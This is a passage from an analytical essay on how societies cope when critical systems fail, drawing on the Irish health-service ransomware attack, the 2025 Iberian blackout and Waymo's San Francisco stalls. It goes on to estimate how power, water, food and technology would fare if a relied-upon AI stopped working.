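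Radiotherapy suffered most. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that all five public centres stopped treatment, interrupting it for 513 patients. The centres didn't know who those patients were or how many sessions each had received, so they appealed through the national media for patients to phone in, asked family doctors for letters, and searched confidential waste bins for notes. Paper couldn't replace the computers because the treatment machines needed plans stored on those computers.

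Private clinics were unaffected and took urgent cases. The HSE had arranged in January 2021 to use private hospitals if Covid overwhelmed its own, and it extended that agreement to cover the attack. Each transferred patient still needed a new scan and a new plan. In the Dublin network, patients with the most urgent cancers missed one to three working days of treatment. In Cork, half of such patients missed at least six, and some missed 17. All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May, 11 working days after the attack. To make up for the missed treatment, they treated people six days a week and often added an extra session.

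Chemotherapy carried on with little disruption, because Irish hospitals hadn't yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally.

The army, the police, the national cyber security centre and private specialists all helped with the recovery, but the most useful help came from the criminals. On 20 May, without being paid, they posted a key that would unlock the files. The HSE's backups were designed mainly to restore one system at a time, and PwC thinks that restoring from them would have taken considerably longer and lost a significant amount of data. Even with the key, only about half of the applications were working a month after the attack. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

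The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the Health Service Executive's spending on the attack at €51 million in 2021. That figure leaves out the time staff spent keeping paper records and later typing them in, and the costs of hospitals run by voluntary bodies. The auditor also found that nobody had worked out the long-term effect on patients. Covid was causing cancellations at the same time, which makes the harm hard to measure.

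The HSE was good at handling emergencies such as storms and epidemics, but its planners assumed that the computers would keep working. Nobody had listed which systems to restore first. Staff had to draw up phone lists during the crisis, and often couldn't access recovery instructions because there were no printed copies.

### Sixteen hours without electricity

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that a small part of southern France also lost power very briefly and that the rest of Europe's grid was undisturbed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that its expert panel blamed a combination of faults, including gaps in voltage control. People lost the electricity supply itself and everything that needed it, but AI didn't cause the blackout.

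The grids in Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, Digital Substation reports. Nobody can diagnose a failing grid and take over by hand that quickly, so human operators were useful mainly for restoring power afterwards. They had plans for restarting a dead grid, which is difficult even with every expert available. Restarting took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

*Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the European Union's energy regulator, ACER, reports that hydroelectric plants and power lines from France and Morocco helped restore supply. If a single AI had been running the grids of Spain, France and Morocco and had stopped, Spain would have had much less help.

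Soon afterwards, Spain's main employers' federation, CEOE, made a quick, unaudited estimate that the blackout had cost the country about €1.6 billion. Improvised backups also harmed some people. In Galicia, three members of one family died, apparently from the fumes of a generator they were running at home.

### Robotaxis at dark junctions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Human drivers and Waymo's driverless taxis are both supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but the taxis sometimes send a request to a remote centre for a person to confirm that their choice is safe.

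Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 of them stalled. At least 63 times, someone had to go out and retrieve a car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

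Power in San Francisco began failing at 1:09 p.m. (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). A little after 7 p.m., a Waymo spokesperson announced that the company had suspended its robotaxi service (Mission Local, 2025). Waymo resumed service the next afternoon.

Waymo did have a human fallback, and says it had worked in smaller power cuts. The number of staff needed to answer cars promptly is roughly

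staff = N × r × s

where N is the number of cars, r is how often each one asks for help per hour, and s is how many hours an answer takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each ask once every ten hours and that each answer takes two minutes. Three or four people can cope. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, prompt answers would take 200 people. A team of ten would fall behind at once, and most of the cars would soon be sitting at junctions. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car.

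An office where one person supervises fifty AI agents has the same weakness. The office can pay just one supervisor because the agents rarely need help at the same moment, but that person can't keep up when one problem leaves all fifty needing help at once.

Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should prevent a similar jam, but the cars will also depend less on human confirmation, so the company may have less reason to employ people who can provide it.

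### Fallbacks that happened to be there

Few of the substitutes that helped in these cases had been designed for the purpose.

| What people lost | What they used instead | Why it was available | When the original came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Copilot and their own knowledge | Programmers already had both | About 4 weeks |
| Delta flights | Other airlines | Some airlines used different security software | 6 days |
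| Public radiotherapy in Ireland | Private clinics | The HSE had made an agreement for Covid | Up to 11 working days |
| Other Irish health records | Paper | Some services had never given it up | Up to about 4 months |
| Electricity in Spain and Portugal | Generators and batteries | Hospitals and some households owned them | 12 to 16 hours |
| Robotaxis in San Francisco | Cars with human drivers | Human drivers still worked in the city | Less than a day after the suspension |

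The grid restart was the best-prepared response. The planning probably shortened the harm, but nobody can say by how much without a similar blackout in a country that had no plan. The Irish agreement with private hospitals clearly helped. Staff hadn't rehearsed using it in a cyber attack, but the legal and management work was already done, so urgent patients could move within days.

Paper records look like an even better fallback. A staff member told Moore and colleagues that the attack had a "negligible" effect on services that still used paper. In some homes for older or disabled people, staff found more time to talk to residents. PwC also concluded that paper-based services were arguably the best equipped to keep going.

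But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the computerised services. Many of the services still on paper provided community care, where a week's delay is usually less dangerous than in a cancer ward. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy are a closer comparison. Chemotherapy did far better, though a nurse can set up a drip from a handwritten prescription and nobody can aim a modern radiotherapy machine from one. Radiotherapy needed a separate copy of its data, and Flavin and colleagues recommend keeping details of current patients on another computer.

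Most hospitals would not want to stay on paper in case of an attack. Electronic records are useful every day, while attacks like this are rare, and PwC took the amount of paper in use as a sign of how badly the Irish health service needed modernising. As with Britain's old grid software, people will usually have good reasons to get rid of older systems that would have helped them in an emergency.

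Much of what helped in these cases was therefore left over from an earlier way of working. A country that had relied on a superintelligence for decades would probably have less of this left. Its hospitals might have no paper forms, for example, and its taxi firms might have no drivers.

### Switching and waiting

People switched quickly when the alternative was already on their computer or in their street. During the San Francisco power cut, a resident told Newsday that his Uber driver "had to swerve through" five stalled Waymos to pick him up. An Italian programmer could open Copilot in seconds. Cancer patients needed days, because a clinic can't safely continue treatment begun elsewhere without planning it again. Most people in Spain and Portugal couldn't switch to another grid.

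Switching also depends on spare capacity. Suppose three AI companies of equal size each use 80 per cent of their computing power, and one of them fails. The other two can spare 20 per cent each, or 40 per cent of one company's capacity, so they can take on only half of its work. If two companies fail, the third can take on only an eighth of their work, and somebody has to decide whether hospitals or advertisers go first. Ireland's cancer centres had this problem and dealt with it well by agreeing on a national order of priority within days.

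Everyone else mostly waited. Irish hospitals postponed appointments for low-risk patients, and Delta's passengers slept in airports. In Italy, the rate of software releases returned to normal within a few days. Waiting was sensible because people expected the system to come back and could catch up afterwards.

If an AI stopped responding and nobody knew why, people would probably wait at first too. They would have less information than the HSE, which had a ransom note. If the AI had left for good, each week of waiting would use up fuel and medicine that a country needed while it trained new operators. But if the AI had only crashed, a government that ordered an immediate return to manual control would cause a lot of needless disruption.

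## How the loss could spread through power, water and food

How long people could safely wait for a silent AI to respond depends on how much each service has in store and what it needs from the others. Nobody has worked this out for AI, but researchers have studied long power cuts, which would do much of the same damage. The fullest account, *What happens during a blackout* (2011) by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, was written for Germany's national parliament and describes what would follow if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Florian Jehn summarises it in English in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*.

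Losing AI could be easier to recover from than the blackouts in these studies, because it might leave the power lines and pumps undamaged. But it could also be worse, because waterworks, warehouses and hospitals might lose their AI at the same time as the grid.

### The first hours

Suppose the imaginary country's AI stops at two o'clock on a winter afternoon. The lights stay on at first, because the power stations keep running at the level the AI last set and simple governors on the turbines correct small mismatches between supply and demand. But by six o'clock people are at home cooking, and demand has risen from 36 gigawatts to 42. If the governors can add only 2 gigawatts, somebody has to get other power stations started, probably by telephone. Otherwise the frequency of the supply falls, and automatic relays cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. If that isn't enough, the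 power stations disconnect to prevent damage, and the whole grid loses power.

The grid's operators therefore have about four hours to decide that the AI isn't coming back. If they decide in time, the country may have only rolling power cuts; otherwise, the time limits in the table begin.

Most of these limits come from Petermann and colleagues and from Jehn's summary. The 24-hour limit for hospitals comes from *Knowledge gained from a 31-h power outage in Berlin Köpenick*.

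| Service | What it needs from the others | How long it lasts without grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | Power and signals | Minutes |
| Fixed-line phones and internet | Power | Minutes to hours |
| Mobile phones | Power at the masts | Overloaded within minutes, then failing as backup power runs out |
| Tap water | Power for pumps, chemicals by road | Most systems stop almost at once, except where water runs downhill |
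| Petrol and diesel | Power for the pumps | Private car use drops sharply after a day |
| Government networks | Diesel for generators | 2 to 3 days |
| Shops | Lorries, and phones to place orders | A few days |
| Hospitals | Diesel, water and medicines | About 24 hours on their own fuel, about a week with outside help |

Diesel is the weak point in several of these services. A large hospital's generator might burn 200 litres an hour, or 4,800 a day. Five hundred such hospitals would need 80 tanker loads a day, which isn't many for a whole country. But with the phones dead, it would be hard to find out which hospitals are about to run out. If an AI had been planning the deliveries, there may be no list of hospitals on paper. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* reports that fuel shortages after the hurricane hit Puerto Rico in 2017 made the power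 cuts worse for people on dialysis and people who used medical equipment at home.

### When two failures feed each other

A grid needs communications and control systems to run, and those systems need electricity. Yacov Haimes, an engineer at the University of Virginia, and his co-workers developed a way to calculate how such losses build up. Haimes and Jiang's *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001) adapts a model of the economy for which Wassily Leontief won a Nobel prize. The equation is

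x = Ax + c

In Leontief's version, x is what each industry produces, A is how much each industry uses of the others' products, and c is what consumers buy. In the version for failures, x is the share of each service that isn't working ("inoperability"), c is the initial damage, and A is a table of how strongly each service depends on the others. An entry of 0.6 means that if one service fails completely, 60 per cent of the service that depends on it fails too.

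As an invented example, suppose a country loses 50 per cent of its control systems when its AI stops. Power loses 0.6 of whatever share control loses, and control loses a further 0.8 of whatever share power loses:

control = 0.5 + 0.8 × power

power = 0.6 × control

Losing half of control removes 30 per cent of the power. That removes another 24 per cent of control, which removes another 14 per cent of the power, and so on. Each round does 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 times as much damage as the one before, so the total loss of control is 0.5 / (1 − 0.48), or 96 per cent. Power falls by 58 per cent, although nothing damaged it directly.

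The same arithmetic can be used to compare fallbacks.

| | Control out | Power out |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 96% | 58% |
| Engineers can work by hand, so power loses only 0.3 of what control loses | 66% | 20% |
| Control systems have batteries, so control loses only 0.4 of what power loses | 66% | 39% |

The two fallbacks are equally good at breaking the loop, but the engineers save twice as much of the grid because they also reduce the initial damage to it.

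The model is much too simple to predict a real collapse. If the initial damage in the example were 55 per cent instead of 50, the model would put control 106 per cent out of action, which is impossible. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) recommends the model for changes that are small compared with the whole economy. It also notes that the basic version leaves out time and doesn't let anyone switch to a substitute. The model's entries come from figures on what industries buy from one another, which are a poor guide to what an industry can survive without. Water is cheap, so a factory's spending on it is a very poor measure of what would happen if the supply stopped.

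The model also leaves out rationing. Even with 58 per cent of power lost, the rest would more than cover hospitals and waterworks, which use only a few per cent of a country's electricity. If engineers can direct the power to them, nobody has to die of thirst. People also improvise, for example by running a pump from a tractor.

The basic model makes repair look too easy. Its equation returns both services to full strength once the initial damage is gone (c = 0), but in a real city the pipes may have frozen by then, and the pump operators may have left to look for food.

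### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have pumps, fans and controls to run before they produce anything. They normally take this electricity from the grid. Restarting a grid that has no outside supply is called a black start.

To restart a grid after a blackout, engineers begin with a station that can start on its own, such as a hydroelectric plant that needs only a battery to open its gates. They use it to power a line to a larger station. Then they connect some customers, because the generators need a steady load. They build several of these small "power islands" and gradually join them, matching the frequency and timing of the current before closing each switch. Operators have to reconnect demand at the same pace as they restore generation, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Power outage*.

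Small islands are delicate. When operators connect a new load, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f × P / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the new load, S is the capacity of the generators running, and H is how many seconds their spinning parts could supply full power from momentum alone, typically about 4. If an island with 500 megawatts of generators takes on a town that needs 50, the frequency falls from 50 hertz by about 0.6 hertz per second. In Britain, relays start cutting customers off at 48.8 hertz, so the turbines have about two seconds to respond. On a national grid of 30,000 megawatts, the same town would make almost no difference. After a long power cut, the town may also draw twice its usual load, because all the fridges and water heaters come on together.

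An inexperienced crew could easily connect too much, lose the island and have to start again. Control room staff also have to stay in contact with power stations, substations and the companies that supply each town, while the batteries in the telephone network run down. Substations also need batteries to work their switches. The best time for a black start is therefore the first few hours, when a country that had just lost its AI would still be working out what had happened. *Insights and decision support for home health care services* recounts that Italy, whose engineers knew how to run the grid, needed about 19 hours to restore all its regions after a nationwide blackout in 2003.

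People can retry a failed restart as long as the equipment survives. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks, told Congress this in 2008, in a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). When the north-eastern United States lost power in 2003, protective circuits disconnected everything in time, so nothing burned out and power was back within two days. Graham worried that a pulse would destroy those circuits, and that operators who didn't understand what had happened might then do further damage.

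If an AI-run grid still has simple relays that work without the AI, the country loses power but the grid's equipment stays intact. Without those relays, the first collapse could wreck large transformers, which manufacturers take 12 to 24 months to build even when industry is working normally.

### The first week

If the restart fails, water is the most urgent problem, since people can live for only about three days without it. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells, separate from the normal supply, which it built in case of war. Jehn puts their capacity at 15 litres per person per day, about a tenth of normal use but enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing. On average, each well would serve 16,000 people and have to deliver about 170 litres a minute, day and night, so many people would have to walk a long way and queue. The authorities plan to reveal the locations only in a major disaster,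 so they would need a way to tell everyone. Petermann and colleagues think battery-powered radios would work best.

A country without such wells would have to send water by lorry. *When the lights went out* reports that Portugal's 2025 blackout lasted less than a day but still affected the water supply in areas that relied on electric pumps, and that clinics generally had no backup power.

Health care declines almost as quickly. By Jehn's account, hospitals are struggling within a day. Over the next few days, most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies close, and dialysis centres and nursing homes need to move at least some of their patients, though it is unclear where. After about a week, most patients who need life-critical care probably die.

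Food runs short even though Germany has large stocks, because they are held at a few big sites and the phones and lorries that connect those sites to shops have stopped. Frozen food spoils within days. Animals in closed sheds can die within hours once the ventilation fails. Many households can't cook the food they have. Graham accepted an estimate that the average city has food for about three days, although the food in people's cupboards would last a little longer than that.

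Fuel could last much longer than the stocks at petrol stations. Members of the International Energy Agency have to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. If a government reserved fuel for farms, food lorries, emergency services and generators, and these used a fifth of the country's normal consumption, 90 days' supply would last about 15 months. But some of the stock is crude oil, which can't be used as fuel without a working refinery.

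Petermann and colleagues conclude that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole". They based this on interviews and careful reasoning because they lacked the budget to build a model, and according to Jehn, they think predictions beyond a week are mostly impossible. Their conclusion is best read as a warning about Germany's preparations in 2011. There is little evidence about longer outages. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) found 104 papers on how energy disruptions affect society, but very few modern societies have gone without power for months.

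### Months without industry

After the first few weeks, the main concern is food. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model of the American food supply that links the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. They checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough food for everyone if they shared it fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse hit most of the country and recovery took a year, there could be famine. Jehn reports that in the more pessimistic version of that case, the available food falls below half its normal level.

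David Denkenberger, who co-wrote that study, also co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which has done most of the research on feeding people without industry. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from ALLFED and elsewhere, estimated how much maize, rice, soya and wheat yields would fall if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. In the first year, with farmers rationing the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 per cent below normal.

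Farms now grow roughly 6,000 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, including what people feed to animals. If all crops fell by as much as these four, 3,100 to 3,900 would remain, still more than the roughly 2,300 a person needs. In an earlier ALLFED study, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded that farming methods that don't need industry could feed everyone several times over.

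But the food would often be in the wrong place. Moersdorf and colleagues expect yields to fall by up to 75 per cent in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, while most African countries, which use less machinery and fertiliser, would lose much less. They think they have probably underestimated the losses, because they lacked the data to include modern crop varieties. People would have to ship grain to the hungrier regions even though ports had stopped working. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the world's food trade as resilient to small shocks but vulnerable to large ones.

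For a country that had lost its AI, the more serious omission is knowledge. Moersdorf and colleagues mention farmers' knowledge among the things that affect yields, but they model only the loss of machines and supplies. Britain would probably have enough workers for the harvest. It grows about 1.7 million hectares of wheat, and a worker with a sickle can cut about a tenth of a hectare a day. Bringing in the harvest in 20 days would take 850,000 people, a little over 1 per cent of the population, plus many more to bind and thresh it. But the cutters would also need 850,000 sickles and someone to teach them how to use one, and there might be very few people who could if AI had done all the farming for decades.

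ALLFED has also studied needs other than food. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could have water, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term. A 2025 study listed among ALLFED's highlights examines how to generate electricity from cars modified to run on gas from wood. These studies show what is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about what frightened people without phones would manage to organise before the food ran out.

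### Would 95 per cent of people die?

In Stock's story of the AI that switches itself off after a century of service, 95 per cent of people are dead within months. He gives no calculation, but his figure is close to the often-repeated claim that an EMP attack would kill nine in ten Americans within a year.

That claim entered the public debate through a novel. At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished book, *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes high above the United States and destroys the country's electronics. A year later, 90 per cent of the population is dead, and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic. Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He said nobody had experience of such a loss, and reasoned that 10 per cent of Americans, or 30 million people, was about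 as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

The United States had about 30 million people in 1860, but its land could feed more. By 1900 the country had 76 million people, with almost no tractors and hardly any electricity on its farms. Those people, however, had millions of horses and knew how to farm with them. Graham's comparison is therefore a poor guide both to how many people the land could support and to how many would survive the change. His commission had helped pay for Haimes's research, but the EMP case study Haimes presented measured lost production and earnings, not deaths.

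Others soon repeated the number or gave similar ones. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) that an EMP could kill "9 of 10 Americans". The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?* reports that former CIA head James Woolsey put the toll at two-thirds and said other experts put it closer to 90 per cent. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, says in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* that it estimated the toll of more than a year without power at "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more".

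The physical effects of a pulse are also uncertain. Bartlett suggested at the hearing that most people would have to walk because only old cars would still work, and Graham replied that the commission's tests supported this. But when the commission exposed 55 cars and trucks to a simulated pulse, six needed restarting and a few more had minor faults such as blinking dashboards, according to an account quoted by Lifehacker Australia. May, Barnes and colleagues ran 700 simulations for *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) because nobody knows how badly a pulse would damage a grid.

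Real blackouts have killed far fewer people. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, found about 167 more deaths in Spain than expected by the end of the second day after the power cut, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no detectable increase in Portugal. Over the whole week they found no clear increase in Spain either, perhaps because some of those who died were already very frail.

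The closest thing to a test of a long outage happened in Puerto Rico, where people went without power for 84 days on average after Hurricane Maria. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* estimates that the hurricane and its aftermath killed 4,645 people, about 0.14 per cent of the population. The estimate is very uncertain, and the storm itself caused some of the deaths. Puerto Rico also received food, fuel and engineers from the mainland, and such help would be unlikely to arrive if AI had been lost everywhere.

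| Situation | Deaths | Share of population | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, less than a day without power | 167 | 0.0004% | Death records |
| Puerto Rico, 84 days on average | 4,645 | 0.14% | A household survey |
| United States, a year after an EMP | About 270 million | 90% | A novel, and Graham's comparison with a rural economy |
| World, months after an AI switches off | Not given | 95% | Stock's thought experiment |

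Washington Examiner's *Warning* reports estimates of 574 deaths if the United States lost power for one day and more than 200 million if it lost power for a year. The one-day figure is reasonable, since Spain's extra deaths, scaled up to the American population, would come to about 1,200, with a range of roughly 200 to 2,100. But 574 deaths a day for a year would be about 210,000, or about a thousandth of the yearly estimate. Nearly all the deaths in that estimate must therefore come from conditions getting worse as stocks run out, and no blackout has been long and widespread enough to measure that effect.

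To kill most people within months, a collapse would have to deprive them of food or safe water. Losing medicine alone would not kill that many. About 550,000 Americans are on dialysis and roughly 2 million have type 1 diabetes, together less than 1 per cent of the population, though many others would die without intensive care or other drugs.

The food studies suggest a rough limit on deaths from hunger. If half the normal food supply remained and none was wasted, it could feed half the population at their normal rate. For hunger alone to leave only 5 per cent of people alive, the supply would have to fall to about a twentieth of normal. In Blouin and colleagues' model, it stays far above that level if repairs are finished within months. Disease, thirst and violence could kill many more people, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

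Stock reaches his figure of 95 per cent by assuming a society much more helpless than any in these studies. By the time his AI switches off, people have no seeds, no simple tools, no knowledge of farming and no access to their digital libraries. In such a world his figure might be right. But in his scenario people also spend the century installing cheap electric generators everywhere, and if some had a manual switch, they could keep the wells running.

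## Could people rebuild, and how far would technology fall?

People who got through the first months without AI would depend on things they couldn't yet replace, such as transformers, pumps, lorries and the knowledge of retired engineers. They would gradually lose these as the machines wore out and the engineers died. Rebuilding in time, the fourth link in the chain of conditions, would require training enough workers and restarting production before too many of the old machines failed.

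### Ten years of transformers

Every grid needs large transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near towns. A factory takes a year or two to make one, and customers also have to queue. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about 120 weeks in 2024, and at up to 210 weeks for large ones. But transformers are durable. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, found in a 2015 survey that fewer than one in a hundred fails badly in a typical year, and many last 40 years or more.

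Suppose the imaginary country has 1,000 large transformers and 40 spares, and 10 transformers fail each year. The spares last four years. If the country can then lose another 60 without replacing them, by rerouting power and cutting off some customers, it has ten years to start making 10 a year. With an intact factory and experienced staff, it might need two or three years. If robots that no longer respond had been running the factory, people would have to equip a workshop and learn to wind the coils by hand. Even if that took eight years, they would be producing transformers in time.

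Worse assumptions would shrink or eliminate this margin. If poor maintenance tripled the failure rate, the ten years would shrink to little more than three. If the grid had no protective relays and its first collapse burned out 150 transformers, the country would be short of them from the first day. A transformer factory also needs special magnetic steel, copper wire, insulating paper and refined oil. People would have to restart all of these industries in time, and transformer production could not begin until the last of them was running.

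Even so, transformers are relatively easy to make, because engineers have built them since the 1880s and they work without chips. Advanced chips are much harder. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from very many suppliers. A country could keep old computers going for perhaps 20 or 30 years by taking parts from dead ones, but it would probably not rebuild the chip industry before those parts ran out. Some technology would therefore return within a few years, while the rest would be gone for generations.

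A society can also begin to recover and then run out of supplies again. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a society's technology T grows by r each year while it uses up its resources, R₀ at the start, at a rate of δ a year. When the resources run out, technology falls to a fraction c of its level. After a dormant period, the society gets back a fraction f of its original resources, which include surviving infrastructure and stored reserves. It follows from these rules that technology regains its old level before the next shortage only if

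f × R₀ / δ > (1 − c) × T / r

To recover, a society needs its restored resources to last until it has regained the technology it lost. In the "Wild West" scenario, where society is fragmented and competitive, resources first run out after about 467 years, unless a random disaster strikes sooner. Technology then falls by 70 per cent. The restored resources last 47 years, but regaining the lost technology would take almost 600, so the society collapses again from a lower level.

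Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit each scenario's story rather than measuring them, so the model can't forecast anything. The rate at which people use up resources and the fraction they recover had the most consistent effect on the results, so these may be the factors to look at. The model is also too optimistic about survivors' prospects in one respect, because nothing in it wears out during the dormant period, whereas real pumps would rust.

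### The case for recovery

Hardly anyone has studied how humanity would recover from a global collapse. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent the most time on it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. She wrote a long draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She starts from a scenario in which nearly everyone is dead and the survivors' descendants are hunter-gatherers, which is far worse than most losses of AI would be.

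The philosopher William MacAskill considers a similar disaster in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a video summary by A Happier World, he argues that if 99 per cent of people died, 80 million would be left, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, and they would have modern tools, buildings and libraries. Some would know how to farm, and there is a decent chance that some would be chemists or aircraft engineers. The video also describes Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people. Water pumps and a few trains were running again within days, and the population recovered within a decade. But the rest of Japan could help, so Hiroshima is weak evidence about a global collapse.

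Rodriguez lists what the survivors would find. Some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years, reinforced concrete for hundreds, and wooden buildings only for decades. Survivors could keep vehicles running for decades on alcohol or wood gas, using parts from abandoned ones. Inventors needed two or three centuries of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screw, but survivors could pick one up and use it to cut more. The world also has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

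She then estimates how much faster people would industrialise the second time. The first time took about 10,000 years from the beginning of farming.

| What would be different | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, including the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
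| Possible distaste for technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise as early as it did, her range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the faster recovery in Rodriguez's estimate comes from institutions and values, and she calls her view of these very speculative. Without them, the other factors multiply the original pace of development by about 0.5 to 9, and her best case becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. At the slow end, people would take longer than they did the first time, even with libraries.

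Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is roughly the chance that humanity avoids natural extinction for as long as recovery takes, given a risk of one in 870,000 a year. She assumes that people who survive long enough will recover, so the estimate excludes the possibility that they never industrialise. It also excludes further wars. She has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

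Florian Jehn, who summarised the German blackout study, looked instead at how long societies took to develop in the past. His *How long until recovery after collapse?*, published in Existential Crunch, estimates about 2,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to farming, another 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 more to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, if the climate is good.

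People who had lost AI but could still farm, read and work metal would have to repeat only part of the last 500 years of technological development. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. He expects a world recovering from collapse to lack that advantage. Old machines and manuals could partly make up for this. A commenter under Rodriguez's draft is much more optimistic, and expects technology to be "well into the 20th century" within ten years of most kinds of collapse.

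### Fuel, fighting and luck

Rodriguez relies heavily on *The Knowledge*, a book by the scientist Lewis Dartnell about how to rebuild civilisation from scratch. But according to MacAskill, Dartnell concludes in his essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) that rebuilding without fossil fuels would be difficult. Dartnell writes that people have already used up "the most easily drainable crude oil" (quoted in Lall, 2015, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*).

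The hardest part of rebuilding would be producing high-temperature heat. According to a passage in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, mirrors can concentrate sunlight enough to raise steam, but struggle to match an iron-smelting blast furnace. Dartnell sees few good options except burning something, though it needn't be a fossil fuel. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. A tonne of iron takes roughly 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, or nearly 3 tonnes of dry wood. If British woodland grows 5 tonnes of wood per hectare each year, making a million tonnes of iron a year would take all the growth from about a sixth of the country's woods. Britain now uses roughly ten times that much steel, so people would have to use less or melt down a lot of scrap.

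Rodriguez thinks there is still enough coal to industrialise again. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. But this coal would be less useful to people who live far from such a mine, and MacAskill worries that easily accessible coal is disappearing fast.

Fuel would matter less if people lost the AI but still had the power stations. Solar panels typically lose about half a per cent of their output each year, so after 30 years they would still produce around 85 per cent of their original output, although the electronics connected to them would need replacing sooner. An AI that ran on sunlight might also have left most of the coal in the ground, but one that built spacecraft might have taken the best ores.

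Fighting could do more lasting harm than a shortage of coal. The optimistic commenter's main worry is that violent competition after a collapse would kill the people who wanted to read books and rebuild. Transformer factories and seed stores would be worth capturing, but an army that captured one might not know how to run it. None of the estimates above includes a figure for the harm from fighting.

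Even so, the researchers most concerned about permanent collapse mostly think it is unlikely. Toby Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe, according to EA Forum's *civilizational collapse*. But in *The Precipice* (2020) he argues that recovery has probably become easier, since civilisation arose independently at least seven times and it is simpler to forge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on recovery, commented under A Happier World's post that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but nobody can rule it out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's.

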